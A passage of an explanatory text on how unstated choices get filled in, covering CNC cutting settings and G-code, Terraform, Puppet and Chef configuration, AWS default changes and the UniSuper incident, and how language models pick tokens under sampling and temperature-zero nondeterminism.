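CAM software can do all this arithmetic and warn when a setting exceeds the machine's limits. Adjusting the settings for a particular job is less routine. In one example, HKUST reduces the bite from 0.12 to 0.06 mm because the cutter sticks out too far from its holder. IMCO's *Adjustments for Ball Nose End Mills* (2021) puts this kind of judgement into a table, which lists reductions in both speed and feed of 10% when the cutter sticks out three to four times its diameter and 30% at five to six times. A machinist may have to slow down further if the bracket bends or the clamps are weak. HKUST says that choosing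 settings has historically been "tribal knowledge" that is hard to pass on.

### Toolpaths and surface finish

The machinist chooses an operation, a cutter and its settings, including the depth of each layer of metal it removes and the distance between neighbouring passes. CAM software then calculates the toolpath. For the pocket, it keeps the centre of a 6 mm cutter at least 3 mm from each wall and clears the metal layer by layer.

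On curved surfaces, the distance between passes affects how smooth the finished part feels. Suppose the designer gives the bracket a gently curved top, and the machinist cuts it with a ball-ended cutter of radius R. Each pass leaves a shallow round groove. If the passes are s apart, neighbouring grooves meet halfway between them in a ridge of height

h = R − √(R² − (s/2)²) ≈ s²/(8R).

With R = 3 mm and s = 0.5 mm, the ridges are about 0.01 mm high. Reducing s to 0.25 mm makes them a quarter as high, about 0.0026 mm, but doubles the number of passes. Covering the 60 mm depth of the bracket takes about 120 passes at the wider spacing and 240 at the narrower. If each pass is 100 mm long and the feed is 2,000 mm/min, cutting takes six minutes with 120 passes and twelve with 240, not counting the turns. The software can calculate the ridge height and cutting time, but somebody has to know whether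 the customer will notice the ridges.

A larger cutter leaves a smoother surface at the same spacing between passes. Loughborough University's *Design & Tech CAD* compares ball-ended cutters 20 mm and 4 mm in diameter, both making passes 1 mm apart. By the formula, they leave ridges about 0.0125 mm and 0.0625 mm high, respectively. But the larger cutter can't fit into tight hollows, so one part may need both.

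Ball-ended cutters also make the spindle speed harder to choose, because a shallow cut uses only the narrow part near the tip. According to IMCO's table, a 6 mm ball-ended cutter has an effective diameter of 3.6 mm when it cuts 0.6 mm deep. At 15,900 rpm, its effective cutting speed is about 180 m/min instead of 300. Reaching 300 m/min would take about 26,500 rpm, which is faster than any of HKUST's machines can run.

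### What G-code leaves out

A program called a post-processor converts the toolpath into G-code for a particular machine, since different machines use different versions of the language. Part of the program for the pocket might be:

```
T3 M6
S12900 M3
G0 X33 Y30 Z5
G1 Z-2 F500
G1 X67 F2800
```

The first line puts tool number 3 in the spindle, and the second starts it turning at 12,900 rpm. G0 moves the cutter quickly to a point 5 mm above the plate. The last two lines lower the cutter 2 mm into the metal and move it 34 mm sideways at the chosen feed.

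These lines do not identify the shape as a pocket or give its tolerance, the alloy, or the reason for choosing 12,900 rpm. A programmer can include this information in comments, but the machine ignores them. G-code does keep some of the meaning of common operations. For example, many machines have a single command for a whole drilling cycle. These cycles can still be translated incorrectly, and *MillBill*'s software rewrites some of them because they are unsafe in the generic output of FreeCAD's post-processor.

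The missing information matters if, for example, the workshop's last 6 mm cutter breaks and the machinist replaces it with a 5 mm one. The program still keeps the centre of the cutter 3 mm from each wall, but the new cutter reaches only 2.5 mm. It leaves an extra 0.5 mm of metal on every side, so the pocket measures 39 × 29 mm instead of 40 × 30. Some programs make the machine correct for the cutter's radius. With other programs, the machinist has to go back to the CAM software, because the machine has no record that the pocket was supposed to be 40 mm wide.

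STEP-NC, the international standard ISO 14649, was an attempt to keep this information. A STEP-NC file describes features, such as a pocket with given dimensions, and the operations for making them. It can include tool requirements and cutting conditions, with or without an exact toolpath. A machine controller with suitable software could then calculate a new path for the 5 mm cutter. It would still need a way to determine whether that cutter was strong enough and how fast to run it, so part of the CAM work would move to the controller. G-code is still widely used, and newer systems such as *MillBill* produce it.

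### Why process planning still needs experts

Computer-aided process planning is meant to automate the choices needed to get from a finished model to a toolpath, including setups, operations, cutters and cutting conditions. According to *MillBill*, researchers have pursued this for decades, but in practice the work still relies on human experts.

Conventional planning programs encode experts' knowledge as rules and tables. A rule might assign a drill to every round hole and a reamer, which enlarges a hole slightly and accurately, to any hole with a tight tolerance. Hoang and colleagues report that rule-based planning and CAM systems can make planning two to ten times faster. These systems work well for common shapes but have trouble with unfamiliar geometry, new materials, changing priorities or an unavailable tool. They do not normally use measurements of force, vibration or heat from the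 machine, so people have to adjust the plan when a cut goes badly.

Another approach is to reuse old plans. Hoang and colleagues describe a system by Guo and colleagues that looks for past parts with similar features and adapts their process plans. For one shaft, planning took about 15 minutes instead of the usual 50 to 80. The method depends on having a suitable old plan, and one shaft is little evidence of how often one is available.

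The choices are also hard to automate because they depend on each other. A smaller corner radius requires a thinner cutter, which bends more and has to cut more slowly. Turning the part on its side may allow a shorter cutter but adds another setup. The best plan for one urgent bracket may be a bad one for ten thousand, where a minute saved on each adds up to nearly seven days of machine time. A planning program therefore needs information about how many parts the customer wants, which machines are free, and how the workshop values speed against tool wear. Much of this information is not in the CAD model.

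### What simulation can check

Because toolpaths have an exact geometric meaning, software can simulate the cut before the machine cuts any metal. *MillBill*'s simulator tests whether the moving cutter passes through a given point, then compares the remaining metal with the CAD model. It treats fast positioning moves as cuts too, so it shows any move that would drive the cutter into solid metal. It would also show the 1.24 mm of metal left in each square corner, and the undersized pocket if the machinist specified the 5 mm cutter.

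Determinism makes this check much more useful because the machine will follow the same G-code that the simulator tested, and a workshop can reuse that code for the next hundred brackets. But a geometric simulation assumes that the cutter stays rigid, the clamps hold and the right metal is on the machine. The program can fail in the same way as the lift with the stronger brake if someone loads stainless steel instead of aluminium. The simulated shape will be identical, but the program will run the cutter at 244 m/min, three times the 80 m/min in HKUST's chart for stainless steel, and probably ruin the cutter.

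Simulation also checks the machining against the CAD model, so it won't reveal that the model itself is wrong. If a customer orders a hundred of the 120 mm brackets for a wall with bolts 80 mm apart, and the designer has used the rule that keeps each hole 10 mm from its end, the simulator will find no errors. The machine will then drill every pair of holes 100 mm apart, as modeled, which is 20 mm too far apart for the bolts.

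## Infrastructure as code: from configuration file to running servers

A cloud system can change at any time, for example when an employee alters a setting by hand or the cloud company alters a default. Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing servers, networks and permissions in text files and having a tool, such as HashiCorp's Terraform, make the real system match them.

### The invoice store in Terraform

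This configuration asks for a bucket in Frankfurt that keeps old versions of a shop's invoices:

```
provider "aws" {
  region = "eu-central-1"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket" "invoices" {
  bucket = "example-shop-invoices"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_versioning" "invoices" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.invoices.id
  versioning_configuration {
    status = "Enabled"
  }
}
```

The first block sets the Region for the AWS provider, a plug-in that turns Terraform's requests into calls to AWS. Each resource block declares something that should exist. The file describes the desired state of the system, and Terraform determines the steps to reach it.

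Terraform first works out the order of those steps by building a dependency graph, as HashiCorp's *Dependency Graph* explains. It finds dependencies mainly by looking for references from one block to another. The versioning block refers to `aws_s3_bucket.invoices.id`, so Terraform creates the bucket first, regardless of which block comes first in the file. It works on up to ten independent items at once. Some dependencies don't appear as references, such as when a server runs a program that uses the bucket, and the engineer has to declare those by hand.

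Terraform then makes a plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it reads the current state of everything it already manages, compares that with the configuration, and proposes changes to remove the differences. On the first run neither item exists, so the plan ends with "2 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". The apply command normally makes a fresh plan, asks for approval, and carries it out.

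Terraform also keeps a record called the state. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* describes its main use as matching each declared resource to a real object. The state also affects how Terraform treats a resource that the file omits. If an engineer deletes both resource blocks from the file, the bucket is still in the state, so Terraform proposes to destroy it. If a colleague created another bucket by hand, it is in neither the file nor the state, so Terraform leaves it alone.

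### Desired state and idempotence

Suppose the shop needs three web servers. An engineer could write a script that adds three servers, or declare that there should be three. If x is the number of servers already running, the script results in g(x) = x + 3 servers and the declaration results in f(x) = 3. Starting from zero, running the script twice results in six servers, while applying the declaration twice results in three.

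An operation f is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect:

f(f(x)) = f(x) for every starting state x.

This matters most when something goes wrong. If the network fails after the second server starts, the engineer can apply the declaration again without counting the servers that already exist.

An idempotent script can leave machines in different states. For example, a script that installs a database only where none exists will leave version 8 on an old machine and put version 9 on a new one, and running it again changes neither machine. Engineers usually want convergence too, which means reaching the same desired state from any starting state. The desired state can still be wrong, since f(x) = 4 is idempotent and convergent but gives the shop four servers when the shop needs three.

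### Drift

Suppose an employee switches off versioning in AWS's web console to save money. The bucket no longer matches the file, a difference known as drift, and the next plan will propose to switch versioning back on. If the employee was right, the engineer should edit the file. Terraform's refresh-only mode updates Terraform's records to match the real system but not the file, so the next ordinary plan would still propose to undo the employee's change.

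Terraform detects drift only when it runs. A team can schedule `terraform plan` every night and set it to return exit code 2 if it finds changes, 0 if it finds none and 1 if it fails. Chef and Puppet, which configure the software on individual servers, usually reapply their files at regular intervals and correct drift without asking for approval.

Terraform may miss drift in a setting that the file omits. If the file left out the versioning block, for example, current versions of the AWS provider would not report that someone had switched versioning on or off.

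### Who makes the remaining choices

The configuration fixes the bucket's name, Region and versioning. Other choices come from elsewhere:

| Choice | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Order of the steps | Terraform's dependency graph |
| AWS account | The login details of whoever runs Terraform |
| Version of the AWS provider | The newest available, unless the team has fixed one |
| Encryption | AWS's default |
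| Public access | AWS's default |
| Which employees may read invoices | Access rules elsewhere in the account |
| Lock against deletion | AWS's default, which is no lock |
| How long to keep each invoice | Nobody |

If the dependency graph is right, nobody needs to think about the order of the steps. Terraform will run without a retention period, but anyone with enough permission could then permanently delete an invoice the day after it arrives.

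The application's own code may not settle such questions either. Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* that source code can reveal which ports and databases a program uses, but not necessarily whether outsiders should be able to reach the program, or whether the system is for testing or for real customers. This is also a difficulty for language models that write configurations.

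### How AWS changed the meaning of an unchanged file

AWS changed two of these defaults in 2023. Before then, it encrypted files only if the owner had asked it to. AWS's *Amazon S3 Encrypts New Objects By Default* announced that it would encrypt every new file with keys that AWS manages. The change took effect on 5 January and also covered new files in existing buckets that had no encryption setting, but not the files already in them, according to AWS's *Default encryption FAQ*. Owners can no longer switch encryption off for new files.

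The second change restricted public access. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, buckets had always been private by default, but an owner could open one by adding a policy or an access control list, an older way of granting permissions. From April 2023, new buckets block any policy that grants public access until someone removes the block, and access control lists have no effect unless the owner enables them. The change extended these defaults, which the web console already used, to buckets created by programs. AWS (2023) reported that it had reached all Regions by the end of the month.

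The same Terraform file therefore produced different buckets depending on the date:

| Date of creation | Encryption of new files at that date | Result of adding a public policy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | None | The bucket becomes public |
| February 2023 | AWS-managed keys | The bucket becomes public |
| May 2023 | AWS-managed keys | AWS rejects the policy |

The December bucket gained encryption in January, but AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) states that the public-access change did not affect existing buckets. If nobody has changed either bucket's settings since, the same mistaken policy would expose the invoices in the December bucket but fail on the May one, even though the two configuration files are identical.

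A third change followed in April 2026. By default, new buckets in nearly all Regions now reject requests in which customers send their own encryption key with a file. According to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*, AWS also changed existing buckets, but only in accounts that contained no files encrypted this way. Whether AWS changed a bucket could therefore depend on the files in another bucket.

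These changes mostly made careless configurations safer, but they also broke some that had been written with care. Terraform files that gave a new bucket an access control list began to fail after April 2023. According to a ticket in Red Hat's bug tracker, the same change caused a "major issue" with the installer for OpenShift, the company's platform for running applications.

The effects of a missing setting can be harder to notice than a failed installation. In September 2024, AWS changed its default treatment of small files in rules that move data between types of storage. If a configuration omitted the relevant setting, the Terraform provider could keep a bucket's existing behaviour instead of adopting the new default. Some users therefore risked paying for moves they had not asked for.

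An engineer can avoid such surprises by writing out every setting that matters, but explicit settings also keep out improvements to the defaults. Someone whose 2022 configuration explicitly left public access unblocked would have kept creating buckets without the new protection.

### The rest of the input

Terraform can be deterministic and still build different systems from the same file, because its input also includes the provider version, the state, the existing system, the account and AWS's behaviour on the day it runs.

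AWS's encryption FAQ shows how the provider version can matter. After the January 2023 change, users of old versions could create a bucket with no encryption settings and then see unexpected drift. An old provider could treat the missing setting as a request for no encryption, while AWS encrypted the bucket anyway. Updating the provider removed the mistaken drift report without any change to the bucket's definition. Terraform can record the chosen provider versions in a lock file so that colleagues use the same ones.

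If the state is lost, Terraform has no record of creating the invoice bucket, so it plans to create it again, and AWS rejects the request because the name is taken. If the configuration file omits the Region, the provider looks for one in the settings of the computer running Terraform, so two engineers may get buckets in different countries.

*IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) reports several of these problems with IaC-Eval, a set of Terraform tasks with reference solutions. Only 59% of the reference solutions produced a valid plan. Some contained errors and others needed missing packages, so the figure does not show how many had once worked. Nekrasov and colleagues replaced AWS with a local emulator, partly because differences between AWS accounts affected the results.

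### Missing order in Puppet

Puppet can apply the resources in a file in any order unless the author declares dependencies. *Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015) gives the example of a file that creates an account for a user called Carol and puts a settings file in her home directory. If Puppet tries to write the settings file before it creates the account, the run fails because the directory does not exist yet. Ten resources with no declared dependencies have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so a test may easily miss one that fails.

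Some bad orders don't cause an error. One file in *Rehearsal* requires two programming languages, Go to be present and Perl to be absent. On Ubuntu 14.04, Go depends on Perl, so the set of acceptable implementations is empty. If Puppet removes Perl first, installing Go reinstalls Perl. If it installs Go first, removing Perl also removes Go. Puppet reports success both times, although neither result satisfies the file.

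Declaring that Puppet must handle Perl before Go makes the outcome predictable but not stable. Suppose both languages are installed. Puppet checks what is present, then removes Perl, which also removes Go. It doesn't reinstall Go, because Go was present when it checked. On the next run, Puppet finds both missing and installs Go, which brings back Perl. The run after that removes both again.

If authors declare an order for everything, their files might not work together. For example, if one module installs tool A before tool B and another installs B before A, Puppet fails with a circular dependency error, even if the order makes no difference.

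The Rehearsal tool looks for such faults without installing anything. It translates each resource into a small program that reads and writes files, then uses a logic solver to search for a starting state from which two permitted orders give different results. It saves time by ignoring the relative order of resources that cannot affect each other. Shambaugh and colleagues tried it on 13 public configurations and found ordering faults in six, one of them previously unknown. Most of the six omitted the dependency between a software package and its configuration file. With all its shortcuts enabled, the tool took less than two seconds per configuration. An earlier prototype that installed the software in different orders took hours to check fewer than ten resources.

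Thirteen configurations are too few to estimate how common the faults are. Shambaugh and colleagues also left out configurations with embedded shell scripts, which can do almost anything to a machine. Rehearsal's results depend on its model of each package, which omits files that the package's own installation script creates.

### Repeated runs in Chef

Chef runs its resources in a fixed order, but a repeated run can still go wrong. Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code* (2013), using public "cookbooks" (packages of Chef configuration). They started each test in a clean container, stopped the run after a chosen task, restarted it from the beginning, and recorded what every task changed. A task that had already succeeded had to succeed again without changing anything, apart from harmless progress such as a database going from "starting"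 to "started".

The tests covered 161 cookbooks, some in several versions, for a total of 298. Across 3,671 test cases, 92 of the 298 (31%) had at least one task that was not idempotent. Chef's built-in resource types are supposed to be safe to repeat, while cookbook authors have to make their own scripts safe, but scripts accounted for only 90 of the 263 faulty tasks. The built-in type with the most faulty tasks, 66, was the one for starting and stopping services, often because cookbook authors had added their own commands to it.

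The Chef cookbook for the web server Tomcat has a fault that is easy to miss because it appears only if a run stops at certain points. The 16th task copies configuration files as the user "tomcat", and the 21st rewrites one of them as the administrator, who then owns it. If the run stops there and starts again, the 16th task no longer has permission to overwrite that file. If the run gets past the 23rd task, the fault doesn't appear, because Chef skips the copying when it finds a new file. Only two of the 23 tests for this cookbook failed.

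The 31% figure does not measure how many servers were broken. Hummer and colleagues chose cookbooks partly for their popularity and use of scripts, and counted different versions separately. Their test was also strict: one cookbook failed because two tasks kept changing the time zone between "UTC" and "Etc/UTC", two names for the same time zone. Each complete run ended with the same setting, so the cookbook as a whole satisfied f(f(x)) = f(x). The results are also from 2013, and several popular cookbooks already had later versions without the faults.

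### The blank parameter at UniSuper

The Chef and Puppet faults came from what authors had written or failed to connect. In May 2024, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, lost part of its computer system because nobody had entered a value.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to early 2023. Google's staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud (a group of servers reserved for one customer) for UniSuper and left one parameter blank. The tool filled in a default that gave the private cloud a one-year term, and Google's system deleted it when the term ended. Google warns customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it received no warning.

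TechSpot reported that the outage lasted from 2 to 15 May and that UniSuper lost access to its backups at Google. But Google Cloud says the backups in its storage service survived and, along with third-party backup software, helped with the recovery.

The tool applied a fixed rule and would presumably have supplied the same term every time. That consistency did not help UniSuper, which wanted its servers to keep running and had no reason to specify that they should still exist after a year. The operators worked for the company that owned the tool and followed its procedures, but they still made the mistake because the default was unknown at the time. A test on the first day would have missed the problem because the private cloud was still working.

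Google retired the tool, corrected the deletion behaviour and checked its other private clouds for the same problem. Another way to prevent this kind of error is to have no default. In Terraform, an engineer can declare an input variable for the number of years to keep invoices without giving it a default value. Terraform then prompts whoever runs it for a number, and an automated run stops if nobody has supplied one. A person in a hurry might still type 1, but they would have seen that they had to choose a number.

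### Reading a plan

A plan lets a reviewer catch a mistake before it takes effect. Suppose an engineer shortens the bucket's name from "example-shop-invoices" to "shop-invoices". AWS buckets can't be renamed, so this small edit to the file produces a plan to destroy the old bucket and its versioning setting and create new ones: "2 to add, 0 to change, 2 to destroy".

The reviewer still has to know what that line means for the business. If the old bucket contains invoices, AWS will refuse to delete it and the apply will fail partway. But if the file sets `force_destroy = true`, Terraform will delete the invoices and then the bucket. A reviewer who doesn't know about that setting may approve the plan, believing that AWS will protect the invoices.

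Someone else may alter the system after a developer shows colleagues a plan but before the developer applies it, so HashiCorp advises checking the final plan again before applying it. Terraform can save a plan and later carry out that exact plan, but the saved file may contain passwords in readable form, so a team has to be careful about who receives it. Some options also make a plan less complete. One skips the check for outside changes, and another limits the plan to selected resources, which can leave drift undetected.

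Teams can use the same plan review to control agents that change cloud systems. A plan compares the configuration with the real system, not with what the owner needs, whether a person or an agent wrote the configuration. An empty plan therefore means only that Terraform found nothing to change. A preview of UniSuper's private cloud would have helped only if it had listed the one-year term and the reviewer had known that the cloud would be deleted when the term ended.

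The first plan for the invoice store doesn't include a lock because the file doesn't specify one. A reviewer who knows Terraform well but has never dealt with tax records would probably approve it. An accountant would know that the shop must keep its invoices for years, but might not realise that the plan allows someone to delete them sooner.

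## How a language model fills a gap in its instructions

A language model can write the Terraform file for the invoice store from a request in plain English. If the request doesn't mention where to keep the files, the model may still have to write something after `region =`. It chooses what to write by calculating probabilities, whereas AWS's software libraries fill the same gap with a fixed value, US East (N. Virginia).

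### From scores to a choice

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain the calculation. The model processes all the text so far, including the request and whatever it has already written, and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the token's probability is

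pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Software called a decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then scores the next one.

Suppose the model has written `region = "` and only three Regions are plausible, with invented scores of 2 for N. Virginia and 1 and 0 for the other two. Real Region names take several tokens, but this example treats each as one. At T = 1 the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of N. Virginia is 7.39/11.11, or about 67%.

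| Region | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| us-east-1 (N. Virginia) | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| eu-central-1 (Frankfurt) | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| ap-southeast-1 (Singapore) | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

To sample from these probabilities, the decoder draws a number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a number below 0.67 selects N. Virginia, one from 0.67 to 0.91 selects Frankfurt, and a higher one selects Singapore. A draw of 0.8 selects Frankfurt. At T = 0.5, the same draw selects N. Virginia, whose range now extends to 0.87. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so sampling is repeatable if everything else stays the same.

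The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software usually takes the token with the highest score instead. This is called greedy decoding.

Suppose the shop's contracts promise storage in the EU, and an engineer who knew this would have chosen Frankfurt. The model chooses Frankfurt 24% of the time at T = 1, 12% of the time at T = 0.5, and never at T = 0. If N. Virginia had been the right answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 would have raised the success rate from 67% to 100%. Greedy decoding (T = 0) always produces the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is what the person wanted.

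Some variation can even be useful, because someone comparing the files from several runs can see that the request left the Region open. Ten runs at T = 1 would include Frankfurt at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.755¹⁰, or about 94%, while ten greedy runs would all give N. Virginia. But Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that models often settle on a single wrong reading, so agreement between sampled runs doesn't prove that the request was clear.

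### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models do not support temperature zero, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). Where the setting is available, it reduces variation but does not always eliminate it. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats of a prompt at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B, both older models.

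The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers to a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, then rounds the total of 1,008 to 1,010.

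Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the order of additions in a language model changes with the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. A common explanation, that a graphics processor does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong for language models. Repeating the same multiplication of two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time.

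In an example from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a server with only one row of four numbers to add may split the row between two processing units, which calculate (a + b) + (c + d). With four rows to add, it can give each unit whole rows, and the unit adds a + b + c + d from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would get 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one. The server is deterministic if its input includes everyone's requests, but each user sees only their own.

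Real rounding differences are far smaller, but they can matter when two tokens have nearly equal scores. If rounding gives a different token the highest score, the model continues from different text, and the rest of the answer may change. In a database query, for example, a few tokens determine whether the program selects only active customers or pending ones as well.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are true.

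The laboratory then replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

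Later work has tried to reduce that slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing determinism could force a whole batch through the slower kernels and cut its throughput by 56%. Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74% and proposed a different method. Their system processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches padded to a fixed size with dummy entries. It can keep using most standard kernels because they give a request the same result wherever it sits in a fixed-size batch. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of the batch-invariant approach. The system doesn't guarantee the same results after a change of hardware or kernel version.

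Besides batch size, the calculation can also change when a server saves its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it for another prompt that starts the same way. To study the effect of this reuse alone, *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, so no other request could affect the batch.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. They varied the batch, how the server divided the prompt, and its reuse of earlier work, then checked whether the token scores matched to the last bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. A mismatch doesn't necessarily change the chosen token, but it means these modes do not guarantee identical answers for every model.

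Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved that its scheduling and kernels preserve the scores, though the proof assumes that some parts, including the kernel compiler, work correctly. They state that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong tokens. In the Region example, Vosti at temperature zero would choose N. Virginia every time.

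### Where the scores come from

During training, developers adjust a model's parameters so that tokens likely to come next get higher scores. A choice that is common in the training text therefore tends to become the model's default. Post-training, in which developers train the model further to give useful answers, can change those defaults. For each request, the text the model is given also affects the scores.

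In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured such defaults in four coding agents, two using Anthropic models and two using OpenAI models. The agents had to add a feature to a small web program for managing tasks. The instructions left open choices such as whether to return a task's identifier as the number 1 or the text "1", and the tests accepted either. With no similar code to copy, the agents picked the default option in 359 of 360 runs across six such choices. Each default was the most direct way to write the code.

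These defaults were almost as predictable as fixed ones, though nobody had written them down as rules. They disappeared when Zhu and colleagues added six similar pieces of code that all used the opposite option and told the agents to follow existing conventions, without mentioning this particular choice. The agents then used the opposite option in 359 of 360 runs.

In the Region example, suppose the model's input shows that the shop's other buckets are all in Frankfurt, and that this raises Frankfurt's score from 1 to 4. At T = 1, Frankfurt's probability rises from 24% to 87%. AWS's fixed default would still be N. Virginia, because it doesn't depend on where the shop's other buckets are.

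Models can also fill a gap well when most people want the same thing. Yang and colleagues, who studied developers' standing instructions, tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 on 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. Yang and colleagues think model developers probably build in the format requirements during post-training.

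Existing code is a useful guide only if the original programmers' reasons still apply. If a student put the shop's first three buckets in N. Virginia as an experiment, a model that copies them will put real invoices there too. Zhu and colleagues note that code records what earlier programmers chose but rarely why. The agent made the same choice as three existing examples in 96% of runs when they came from the part of the program it was extending, compared with 4% when they came from a neighbouring part.

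Writing down the choice worked better than relying on examples. When all the existing code used the wrong option, a rule that named the right one and gave it priority succeeded in 59 of 60 runs. A code sample in the instructions succeeded in 38, and no run succeeded without guidance. However, someone has to notice the gap before they can write the rule.

### How gaps compound

Even short requests leave several gaps. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, examined code that models had written for 180 ambiguous programming tasks and found an average of 3.8 unstated assumptions in each. For example, a request for a login system that "checks credentials and returns a session token" doesn't specify how to store passwords, when tokens should expire or where to keep sessions. A typical program stores passwords with MD5, an outdated method that makes them easier to crack. Its session tokens never expire,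 and it keeps the sessions in memory, so they are lost when the program restarts.

If n choices matter and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is pⁿ. For twenty choices at 95% each,

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Almost two-thirds of the results would contain at least one mistake. To get all twenty right 90% of the time, the model would need to be right about 99.5% of the time on each.

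Real choices aren't independent, so the chance of getting all twenty right can vary widely even if the model is 95% accurate on each. If all twenty depend on one fact, such as whether the shop is in the EU, the model gets them all right or all wrong, and the chance is 95%. If ten depend on that fact and the other ten are independent, there are effectively eleven independent choices, and the chance is 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. If every run contains exactly one mistake, and the mistakes are spread evenly across the twenty choices, the chance is zero even though each choice is right in 95% of runs.

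An average across choices can be just as misleading. A greedy model that always picks the wrong Region but gets the other nineteen choices right also scores 95%, even though every file it writes is wrong.

Choices depend on each other partly because the model reads its own earlier output. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2025) looks for single tokens where one choice instead of another leads to a different outcome. Code can have a similar effect over a longer period. For each choice in their experiment, Zhu and colleagues picked one of the two options in advance and varied how many nearby files used it. The share of runs that used that option rose from 0% with no such files to 21% with one, 49% with two and 96% with three. If an agent wrote those files itself, an early mistake could become the convention that it follows later. The exact total is therefore a product of conditional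 probabilities,

P(all right) = P(1st right) × P(2nd right | 1st right) × …,

and a good early choice can make the later ones much safer.

Feedback changes the sum again. Suppose a test or a reviewer catches a wrong choice with probability d, and the model then corrects it without breaking anything else. The chance that a choice ends up right rises from p to

p + (1 − p)d.

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.8, this is 0.99, and the chance of getting all twenty independent choices right rises from about 36% to 82%.

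But some mistakes are much easier to catch than others. A misspelt Region name causes an error at once, while a valid Region in the wrong country still gives the shop a working bucket. If feedback corrects every mistake in ten of the choices but can't detect any in the other ten, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and repeating the same tests would not raise it.

### Ordinary software has gaps too

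Benjamin Livshits argues in *The Specification Spectrum* (Imperial College London) that this kind of guesswork is not new. Programmers regularly use libraries without reading their thousands of lines of code. They rely on a short description, a few function names and many unwritten assumptions, which an update can break within days. Livshits calls a machine's guesswork about what a person wants "the same fundamental problem, just inverted", because in conventional programming the person guesses what the library does.

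As the comparison shows, conventional programmers don't specify everything either. UniSuper lost its private cloud through a default that the operators didn't know about, and AWS changed the meaning of Terraform files that nobody had edited. But the inversion matters more than Livshits acknowledges. A programmer who is unsure what a library does can read its code or run it to find out. Running a model's program shows what the program does, but only the shop owner can say whether the invoices were supposed to stay in the EU, and they may not have thought about it.

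Fixed defaults also have practical advantages. An engineer can look up AWS's default Region, which does not depend on how a request is worded. They can also test a library once and then pin it, which means recording the exact version so that everyone keeps using it. The library's defaults then change only when somebody chooses to upgrade. This protection does not extend to defaults in a service that someone else runs, such as AWS's encryption settings.

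Developers can pin some models too, which helps. Yang and colleagues found that after a model update, large declines in success were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One version of GPT-4o, released three months after the previous one, was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Pinning the old version would have avoided this change, but developers still would not have had a list of the model's defaults. The defaults also depend on the prompt. Success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much between prompts as success on stated ones, so testing one prompt may reveal little about how the model will respond to another.

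Livshits recommends reducing guesswork with stricter types and with tests that check general properties of a program on thousands of random inputs. These can reject many wrong programs but miss others. His example test for a sorting function checks only that no item in the result is larger than the one after it, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

A team can get much of the benefit of fixed defaults by keeping the code that the model writes. Once the file contains `region = "us-east-1"`, Terraform will use N. Virginia every time, and an engineer can review or change that line. If the team keeps only the English request and regenerates the file after each edit, the model may choose a different region each time.

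## Experiments on how much detail a model needs

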